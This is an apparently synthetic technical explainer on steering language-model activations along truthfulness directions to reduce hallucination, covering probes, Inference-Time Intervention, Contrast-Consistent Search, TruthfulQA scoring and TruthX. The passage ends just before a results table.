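# Reducing hallucinations by steering language models along truthfulness directions

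## What is a truthfulness direction, and which errors could it correct?

A truthfulness direction, which many papers call a truth direction, is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true and false statements or answers separate. Language models sometimes write fluent but false text, which researchers call hallucination. The usual remedies change the prompt, retrain the model or supply it with documents. Newer methods shift the model's activations towards the true side while it runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed set of vectors to the activations. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) learns the direction in a separate space meant to keep truthfulness apart from meaning.

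### Activations and the residual stream

Suppose a user asks a model, "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module. The attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's vector to another's, so the question mark's vector can receive information about "smash" and "mirror". The feed-forward module processes each token's vector separately, and many researchers regard it as a store of factual knowledge.

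Each module adds its output to the vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. An activation is the vector for one token at one point in this computation, such as the whole residual stream after layer 14 or the output of a single attention head, which often has only 64 or 128 entries.

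This additive design makes steering possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a module adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A researcher can therefore add a vector too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest of the stream.

### Probes, directions and steering

Researchers can also give the model the same question with a prewritten answer, either a true one ("The mirror will shatter") or a false one ("You will have seven years of bad luck"). They record the activation at the last token of each answer and repeat this for many questions. Li and colleagues used 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. Every activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. In a two-dimensional projection, the true answers form one cloud of points and the false answers another. If the clouds lie apart,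 a straight line can separate them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a boundary. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns the sum into a probability that the item is true. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use,

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training examples, w is the list of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is the direction. It points straight across the boundary, from the false side to the true side. Another recipe needs no classifier: take the average activation for truthful examples and subtract the average for untruthful ones. The result, the mean-difference vector, is an arrow from the centre of the false cloud to the centre of the true one. The two arrows agree if the clouds are round and can differ a good deal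 if the clouds are long and slanted.

In real models, the clouds overlap. Li and colleagues found heavy overlap even in the best attention head of LLaMA-7B, where a probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In many other heads, the probes did no better than chance. Accuracy depends on where the boundary is, so many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the items but with the labels reversed. Transfer is how well a probe or an edit learned on one dataset, prompt or model works on another.

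A probe leaves the model as it is. Steering changes the activations during the run, usually by adding a vector:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α, the steering strength, sets how far the activation moves. A positive α moves it towards the true cloud and a negative α towards the false one. Nothing guarantees that the answer will follow. Two separate clouds show that true and false answers leave different traces in the network, and it takes a further experiment to find out whether that difference has any effect on the words that come out.

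### Three sources of false answers

A model's false answers can have different causes, which require different fixes. The model may have the fact stored in its weights but output something else, it may lack the fact and guess, or it may repeat a common misconception.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked models each question six times. They counted a fact as present in the model if all six answers were right and as absent if none was, and left out everything in between. They then changed the prompt around the questions whose facts were present. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under an ordinary prompt, but gave the arctic fox under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. Across three models, two question sets and four kinds of prompt, between 4% and 24% of the reliably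 correct answers became wrong.

Next, the same researchers added an instruction to be factual despite any flaws in the text. It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts that the models held, and at most 3.2% of the errors on facts that they lacked. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were grouped, since every question in the first group already had a prompt that produced the right answer. The results still show that an intervention can mainly correct errors on facts that the models hold.

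Steering has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues state that TruthX cannot add new knowledge to a model, and they suggest combining it with external sources. When a model lacks a fact and has no external source, the best it can do is decline to answer. That calls for a known-unknown direction, which separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot, rather than true answers from false ones. Such a signal may exist, since simple classifiers on the activations distinguished Simhi and colleagues' two kinds of error at rates well above chance.

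A model can repeat misconceptions even if its training data has no gaps. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the text that the model learned from. People often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to repeat it. The paper tested four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a question about smashing a mirror. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The second largest answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest gave the superstition. GPT-3 also answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), but no popular belief explains that error. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on questions about common misconceptions. A later post from TruthfulQA's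 creators, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that among recent models the most capable often score highest.

Steering could plausibly correct a misconception. The web contains both the mirror superstition and corrections of it, so the model's weights may well encode both answers.

How many errors come from missing facts depends heavily on the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, covering two phrasings in each direction (subject to object and back). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter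 model had failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model 23%. The test for knowing is strict, because a model fails it by missing any one of the four questions, and Wikipedia favours prominent facts. The steering experiments of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues mainly used models of about 7 billion parameters, in which missing facts probably account for far more of the errors than they do in the largest models. Step-by-step reasoning is an alternative to steering when a model has encoded a fact but cannot recall it directly. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of such facts.

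### The gap between recognising and generating

The case for steering rests on the observation that models can often recognise a right answer that they fail to produce. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) defines this gap as how much better a model is at judging answers than at generating them. Li and colleagues found a related gap on TruthfulQA, where a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's generated answers. Some of this difference arises because the probe's task is easier, since guessing between true and false is right half the time and writing an answer has no such baseline.

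Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and formed every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. They measured knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the same answers externally, by the probabilities that the model gives to an answer or to the word "True" when asked to check it, and internally, by a linear probe on the activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score in all three models, by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had the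 advantage of being trained on about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations (such as who wrote a book), while the probabilities came straight from the model.

The gap between judging and generating answers is much harder to find when models must also express their judgments as text. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) compared how well models choose among their own answers with how well they generate them. In 54 of 56 experiments, it could not statistically reject the hypothesis that models are no better at choosing. This does not prove that no gap exists, and the strongest models, among them GPT-4-turbo, did have a small advantage at choosing on nearly all tasks. Calderon and colleagues found a clearer gap in a special case. When a question runs in the opposite direction to the source text, models recall the answer less often, but they pick it out of a multiple-choice list about as well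 as when the directions match. These results are compatible with the probe's success. A model's activations can contain a usable signal about correctness that has little influence on the verdict it gives when asked, and steering tries to give that signal more influence on the answer.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

Most of this work measures success on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them.

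The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would be 100% truthful. A second score therefore records whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. The main score for free answers, True\*Info, multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and would give this model zero. Steered models do give such non-committal answers. Zhang and colleagues counted 187 among the 817 with Inference-Time Intervention, 144 with a related method called Truth Forest and 87 with TruthX.

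True\*Info is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, which can differ from the share that are both. In the 2021 tests, 58% of the answers from the best GPT-3 set-up were truthful and 63% were informative, which gives a True\*Info of about 37%, but only 21% were both. Humans graded those answers, whereas later studies usually use two fine-tuned models.

MC1, the multiple-choice score, measures how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the incorrect ones listed. Each question comes with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, though TruthfulQA's creators now recommend a newer version with only two options. Because the model doesn't write an answer, an edit can raise MC1 by making the correct answer the most probable of those listed, even if the model would still write something else. This is a reason to look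 at both MC1 and the score for written answers.

### Statements a model reads and answers it writes

Studies of truth directions measure one of two things, which Poulis and colleagues call input truth and output truth. In a study of input truth, the researcher supplies a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the probe classifies it as true or false. The experiments by Poulis and colleagues are of this type, as is most of the earlier work they discuss. In a study of output truth, the model writes an answer, a grader marks it, and the probe predicts the mark.

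Supplied statements are easier to control. A researcher can pair each question with a true and a false answer, so that the question does not predict the label. When the model writes the answers, the correct ones come mostly from easy questions, and a probe may learn to detect ease or confidence. Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX learn their directions from answers that people wrote, then apply them while the model writes its own. They work only to the extent that truth in supplied answers and truth in the model's own answers correspond to similar directions in the activations.

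Even a probe that predicts correctness on new data may be detecting whether the model would endorse the answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) notes that correctness and endorsement usually coincide, because models tend to endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones. To distinguish the two, it compares correct answers that the model rejects on a second look with wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for truth should score the rejected correct answers higher, and a probe for endorsement should do the reverse. The difference matters most for misconceptions. A model that has learned the mirror superstition may endorse it when asked, and steering towards endorsement would then make the false answer more likely.

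## How is a direction found and added to a running model?

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) uses a set of labelled answers to compute a fixed edit that pushes a few dozen attention heads towards the truthful side at every token. Li and colleagues developed it in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions. All three models are long out of date, but later methods still use many of ITI's parts.

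### The procedure

Li and colleagues ran their labelled question-answer pairs through the model and recorded the output of every head at the last token. In LLaMA-7B, each pair gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. They trained a separate linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs, measured its accuracy on the rest, and kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. They chose K = 48, which is less than 5% of the heads.

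For each selected head, they chose a direction θ, scaled to length 1, and computed σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. (This σ is unrelated to the function σ(z) in the probe formula.) Some heads produce larger numbers than others, and multiplying by σ gives each head a push in proportion to its usual spread. While the model writes, ITI adds the push to the head's output:

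x′ = x + Σ Q (a + ασθ).

Here x is the residual stream before the attention module, x′ is the stream after it, a is the output of one head, and Q is the matrix that converts the head's 128 numbers into the stream's 4,096. The sum runs over all heads in the layer, with θ set to zero for heads outside the top K. ITI repeats the addition for every new token until the answer is complete.

The edit needs no extra computation. Because Q is a matrix, Q(a + ασθ) equals Qa + ασQθ, and the second term doesn't depend on the prompt. It can be computed once for each layer and stored as a bias, a constant vector that the attention module adds to its output:

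b = α Σ σQθ.

Li and colleagues released a copy of LLaMA-2-7B-chat with these constants built in. ITI's main weakness is that it adds the same bias for every question, even if the model was about to answer correctly.

Li and colleagues got better results by editing only a few heads. When they edited all heads, the best True\*Info score on LLaMA-7B was 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for selected heads. They also tried selecting individual entries across all heads. This produced more truthful answers (55.3% against 45.1%), but True\*Info was only 39.2%, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary web text.

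### Probe weights and the mean difference

A small example shows how far the probe's weights and the mean-difference vector can diverge. Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 0.5) for truthful answers and (−1, −0.5) for untruthful ones. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The points in each class then form a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees.

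The mean difference is (2, 1). To get the best linear separator, multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (2 − 0.8, 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = (3.33, −1.67).

The separator points along (2, −1), about 53 degrees from the mean difference (the cosine of the angle is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6). It gives the second number a negative weight, even though truthful answers have the higher average on it, because the two numbers share most of their noise and subtracting some of the second cancels noise in the first. If the clouds are bell-shaped and equally large, the separator classifies 87% of answers correctly and the mean difference 81%.

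The two directions rank differently when used for steering. Along the mean difference, the variance is 1.64 within each class, and the distance between the classes adds 1.25, so the standard deviation is σ = √2.89 = 1.7. With α = 1, steering moves the untruthful mean by (1.52, 0.76) to about (0.52, 0.26), which is most of the way to the truthful mean. A step of the same length along the separator moves it to (0.52, −1.26). The probe would classify this second point as truthful with more confidence than the first, but its second coordinate has moved away from the truthful average of 0.5. An edit can therefore make a probe classify an activation as truthful without making it much more similar to the activations of truthful answers.

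### A direction without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds a direction without knowing which answers are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two versions must be true. A probe could easily end up detecting the word "Yes" instead, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

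L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction is the true one. Li and colleagues used labels to settle that when they tried CCS for steering.

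Across five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs (after correcting for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy did not fall. The weakness of CCS is that any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions can satisfy its loss, whether or not the feature represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent such feature may not be the model's knowledge.

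### Which direction steers best

Li and colleagues tested all three kinds of direction and a random one on LLaMA-7B, using the best α for each. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the edit shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Direction added | α | True\*Info | Truthful | MC1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
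| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference raised the score almost three times as much as steering along the probe weights. But it also disturbed the model more, and its score varied more, with a standard deviation of about 5 points over five runs, compared with 1 point for the probe weights.

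A later experiment removes the first of these doubts by comparing directions at an equal KL divergence on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, constructed a whole family of directions between the two,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best separator and a large λ one close to the mean difference. In the two-number example, λ = 0 gives (2, −1), λ = 1 gives (8, 1), and a very large λ gives (2, 1). They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and the mean difference only 0.60–0.89. Yet on TruthfulQA, the best probe direction widened the model's preference for the true answer over the strongest false one by only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. No other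 member of the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. The measure was the probability of listed answers, so it doesn't show how the written answers would change.

Sadeghi and Becker offer a statistical explanation, which the example can illustrate. Multiplying the separator (2, −1) by the covariance matrix gives (1.2, 0.6), which points along the mean difference again. The separator classifies activations and includes corrections for noise. Steering adds a displacement to the activations, and the mean difference is the displacement between the classes.

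*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also found that the mean difference worked better than probe weights, though the advantage was much smaller in the larger model. The paper took directions from true and false statements about cities and used them to change whether a model labelled statements about Spanish words as true or false. On its scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the probe weights scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

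A mean difference may reflect how likely a statement is as well as whether it is true. In the same work, a vector computed from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements, so a vector could change the labels by making a statement seem more probable.

The choice of direction matters more in some models than in others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two honesty directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that probe weights may be preferable where the classes overlap, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite for a plain added vector. Still, a probe also supplies a boundary,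 which some methods use to decide which tokens to edit. Overlap is a bad sign for steering in any case, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that datasets are easier to steer when their classes separate well along the mean difference.

### Results on TruthfulQA

ITI's best-known result is on Alpaca, whose True\*Info score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna's score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose more, from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. MC1 accuracy improved much less, by 4.1 points on Alpaca and 5.6 on Vicuna.

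For these tests, Li and colleagues learned the directions from one half of TruthfulQA and applied them to the other. This keeps test questions out of the training data, but both halves have the same style and kinds of misconception. LLaMA-7B gained between 1.5 and 4.7 points on three other benchmarks.

With little data, ITI did better than fine-tuning but worse than few-shot prompting. When Li and colleagues allowed each method only 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 30.5% to 43.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 36.1%. Few-shot prompting, which puts the example questions and answers into the prompt, reached 49.5%, and adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the score by another 1.9 points. In the same setting, ITI left MC1 almost unchanged (25.7% before, 25.9% after), so it changed what the model wrote but had little effect on how it ranked the listed answers.

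Steering changed eight of 22 answers about superstitions from false to true and none from true to false. The original model predicted seven years of bad luck from smashing a mirror, while the steered model said that the pieces will break. For stepping on cracks in the pavement, the original answer was that you would break your mother's back. The steered answer was that you might break your own leg, which also counted as true. Other answers changed without improving. When asked where it never stops raining, the original model named the rain forest and the steered model named the desert.

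### How hard to push

Li and colleagues found the best α by trial and error because there is no formula for it. As they increased α, True\*Info rose and then fell.

True\*Info falls partly because of how it is calculated. A stronger push makes more answers truthful, but it also makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. For example, going from 60% truthful and 90% informative to 80% truthful and 60% informative would lower True\*Info from 54% to 48%. The standard TruthfulQA prompt encourages "I have no comment" even without steering, because it instructs the model to reply this way unless it is completely certain.

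Strong steering also damages the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered models towards personas and again found an upside-down U, with the persona most visible at low to moderate strengths. As the strength increased, the answers' coherence and relevance dropped sharply and approached zero at the highest settings.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived this trade-off for a simplified language model steered with a mean-difference vector. In their model, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as α grows. The cost is the increase in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small α it is

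ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²,

where V measures how unevenly the vector favours some next tokens over others. Since the cost has no term proportional to α, the first small push is nearly free, but doubling it quadruples the damage.

A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before it computes the next-token probabilities. When α is so large that αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, the rescaled vector depends only on the direction of v, and the prompt no longer affects the output. Experiments on eleven models matched the predicted curves closely, with some exceptions for particular concepts and layers. Under extreme steering towards "lying", the most probable next words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Steering this strong produces words associated with the concept rather than the behaviour itself. The proof covers vectors added directly to the residual stream, but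 ITI's constants end up in the same stream, so the same limit probably applies.

In the two-number example, α = 1 carried the untruthful mean most of the way to the truthful one, but ITI needed an α of 15 to 20 on LLaMA-7B. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head's output far outside both clouds, so in practice ITI doesn't simply move an activation from the false cloud into the true one. Li and colleagues suggest that such large shifts work because a single head has little influence, so many heads have to move together before the answer changes. A push of 20 standard deviations along random directions barely altered the model, which supports their explanation.

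### The 40-point gap

Li and colleagues justified ITI by the 40-point gap between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the model's own answers. However, the probe has an easier task, because guessing is right half the time for the probe and only 17–20% of the time in MC1.

The different chance levels explain only part of the gap between the probe's 83% accuracy and LLaMA-7B's MC1 score of 25.7%. If the probe's scores for true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width, 83% accuracy corresponds to picking the true answer out of five about 77% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and giving the probe and the model the same options would be a better test.

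*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) ran that test with four options per TruthfulQA question. The probe scored 19.6 points higher than the model on Llama 3.1 8B and 21.3 points higher on Qwen 2.5 7B, about half the gap that Li and colleagues reported for an older model. On most benchmarks of factual knowledge, the difference was close to zero. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was at most 0.2 points.

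It is unclear why TruthfulQA is so different. Park and colleagues suspect that a tendency to give definite answers overrides what models have encoded. Some evidence comes from BBQ, a social bias benchmark in which "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%.

The other possibility is that the probe learns the style of TruthfulQA's answers. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Park and colleagues' probes scored 76.3% and 80.1%, so they may have found little that the tree could not, though the comparison is inexact because the option sets differ. A probe trained on TruthfulQA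 can learn such cues, while the model's own answers involve no training on them. The same cues could end up in ITI's directions. Several of its successes replace a specific false claim with "There is no..." or "Nothing happens...", a pattern that is correct for many TruthfulQA questions but wrong for most others.

A gap can also arise in the last step, where the model turns its scores into a word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half of them did not. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information was therefore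 available from the output scores, without access to the activations. The task was logic, so the proportions may differ for facts.

Even a real gap may be hard to exploit. Gekhman and colleagues, whose matched comparison favoured the probe, used it to choose among 1,000 answers the model generated for each question, but average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. They also note that a probe may detect uncertainty, since recognising that one answer is wrong does not require knowing the right one.

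### What followed

Later researchers often dropped the selection of heads and added a mean-difference vector directly to the residual stream, a method called contrastive activation addition. Park and colleagues tested it on newer models, again with four options per TruthfulQA question:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference added | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7% | 52.8% | 69.5% |
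| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 62.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 60.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 73.6% | 85.8% |

Steering closed 42% of the gap to the probe on Mistral but only 11–16% on the three Qwen models. The model with the lowest starting score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, so ITI's large improvements on the weak models of 2023 are a poor guide to how much a single fixed vector can improve newer ones. Other successors to ITI use several directions, compute a separate edit for each question or, like TruthX, find the direction in a learned space.

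## How does TruthX separate truthfulness from meaning?

TruthX trains a small network to split each activation into two vectors, one for truthfulness and one for meaning, and then edits only the truthfulness vector. Zhang and colleagues designed it to address two weaknesses they saw in ITI. ITI edits only attention heads, although the feed-forward modules may hold much of a model's factual knowledge. It also adds its vectors directly to the activations, which can disturb features the model needs to write fluent text. TruthX edits both kinds of module, and its network is trained to find a space in which truthfulness can change without affecting the rest.

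### Pairs of answers and the tokens they share

Each training example contains a question, a truthful answer and an untruthful one. For a TruthfulQA question about what people can learn in their sleep, a truthful answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep", and an untruthful one is "People can learn languages in their sleep". Zhang and colleagues run the model on the question followed by each answer and record the output of every attention and feed-forward module.

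TruthX keeps only the tokens that occur in both the truthful and the untruthful answer, such as "learn" and "sleep". An activation depends heavily on its own token, so comparing "cannot" with "languages" would mix a difference in truth with a difference between two words. If both activations belong to "sleep", they can differ only because of the text before it.

Some shared tokens provide no contrast between the true and false answers. A language model processes text from left to right, and nothing before "People" differs between the two answers, so that word has the same activation in both. The contrast has to come from shared tokens after the answers diverge. The activation for "sleep" can reflect the difference between a true and a false claim, but it can also reflect the earlier word "cannot". Keeping only shared tokens therefore removes differences between the tokens themselves, but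 not the effects of different wording earlier in the answers.

### Two encoders and a decoder

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The one in TruthX has two encoders, which turn an activation x of 4,096 numbers into two latent vectors of 1,024 numbers each:

h_truth = TruthEnc(x)  
h_sem = SemEnc(x).

A decoder combines the two and converts the result back into an activation:

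x′ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth)).

Attn is an attention operation that uses the semantic vector as the query and the truthful vector as the key and value, so the truthful vector's contribution can depend on the token's meaning. The encoders and the decoder each have two layers of weights and use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they contain about 31 million weights, not counting the attention operation.

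The two encoders are alike except for their names and their places in the formula. They learn to encode different information because of the losses, the quantities that training minimises.

### The losses

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original activation and the decoder's output:

L_recon = MSE(x, x′).

It ensures that the two latent vectors together retain most of the information in the activation, but it doesn't determine which vector holds what.

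The contrastive loss does that. For a latent vector s, it takes a set S⁺ of vectors that should lie close to s and a set S⁻ of vectors that should lie far away:

CTR(s, S⁺, S⁻) = −log [ Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/τ) over S⁺ / Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/τ) over S⁺ and S⁻ ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and τ is a temperature, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose each set contains one vector, with a similarity of 0.8 for the one that should be close and 0.2 for the other. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8 and 2, so the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e²) = 0.998 and the loss is 0.002. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give a fraction of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. With the low temperature, training makes little change to vectors that are already well separated and concentrates on those that are not.

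In the truthful space, S⁺ contains the vectors with the same truth label and S⁻ those with the opposite label. Writing H⁺ and H⁻ for all the vectors from truthful and untruthful answers,

L_truth = CTR(h⁺_truth, H⁺_truth, H⁻_truth) + CTR(h⁻_truth, H⁻_truth, H⁺_truth).

To lower this loss, the vector for "sleep" in a true answer has to be close to the vector for "mirror" in another true answer and far from the vector for "sleep" in the false answer. Encoding which word it is doesn't lower the loss.

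The semantic space uses the opposite arrangement:

L_sem = CTR(h⁺_sem, h⁻_sem, other H⁺_sem) + CTR(h⁻_sem, h⁺_sem, other H⁻_sem).

The semantic vector for "sleep" in the true answer has to lie close to the one for "sleep" in the false answer, and far from those for other tokens in true answers. The vector it should match has the opposite truth label, and the vectors it should avoid have the same label, so any trace of truthfulness in the semantic vector raises the loss. This is how TruthX separates truthfulness from meaning. "Meaning" here covers only the word in its setting, not what the answer claims, so two answers that contradict each other should get nearly the same semantic vector for "sleep".

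The editing loss prepares the decoder for its later use. Training swaps the truthful vectors within a pair and decodes the mixtures:

x⁺→⁻ = Dec(h⁺_sem + Attn(h⁺_sem, h⁻_truth))  
x⁻→⁺ = Dec(h⁻_sem + Attn(h⁻_sem, h⁺_truth))  
L_edit = MSE(x⁻, x⁺→⁻) + MSE(x⁺, x⁻→⁺).

If the decoder receives the semantic vector from the true answer and the truthful vector from the false one, its output should match the activation from the false answer. Without this loss, the decoder would see only vectors that belong together, whereas steering gives it a semantic vector and an altered truthful one. The total loss is the plain sum of all the parts:

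L = L_recon + L_truth + L_sem + L_edit.

### One direction, many edits

After training, Zhang and colleagues compute the truthfulness direction as the difference between the two averages in the truthful space:

δ = mean(H⁺_truth) − mean(H⁻_truth).

This is a mean-difference vector again, but in the learned space of 1,024 dimensions instead of the model's own activations. While the model writes, TruthX encodes the current activation, shifts its truthful vector by δ in both directions, and decodes both results. The edit is the difference between the two outputs:

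Δ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ)) − Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ))  
x̂ = x + αΔ.

The original activation x stays in the sum, so the decoder's imperfect copy never replaces it. Any reconstruction error that the decoder's two outputs share cancels in the subtraction.

The edit Δ varies between tokens even though δ is the same for all of them. For example, a decoder might add one semantic number to one truthful number and apply ReLU, with δ = 1. If the two numbers for a token add up to 3, the edit is ReLU(4) − ReLU(2) = 2. If they add up to 0, it is ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) = 1. If they add up to −2, both terms are zero and the token stays unchanged. Without ReLU, the edit would be 2 in all three cases, so a fully linear version of TruthX would add a constant vector, much as ITI does. Because TruthX's edit depends on the activation, it can't be stored as a constant bias, and the auto-encoder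 has to run for every token.

The two decoded points are 2δ apart in the truthful space, twice the distance between the centres of the truthful and untruthful clouds, so even α = 1 is a large step. At α = 4.5, the step would be about nine times that distance if the decoder responded linearly.

### Which modules to edit, and how strongly

TruthX edits ten of the 64 modules in a 32-layer model. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues classify activations from a validation set by whether the truthful vector has a higher cosine similarity to the truthful centre or to the untruthful one. They keep the ten modules where this classification is most accurate. Accuracy reaches about 90% in some layers and was highest in layers 10 to 20, where editing a single module also helped most. It was about the same for attention and feed-forward modules, which supports editing both.

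The next table gives True\*Info scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scores 31.90% without editing.

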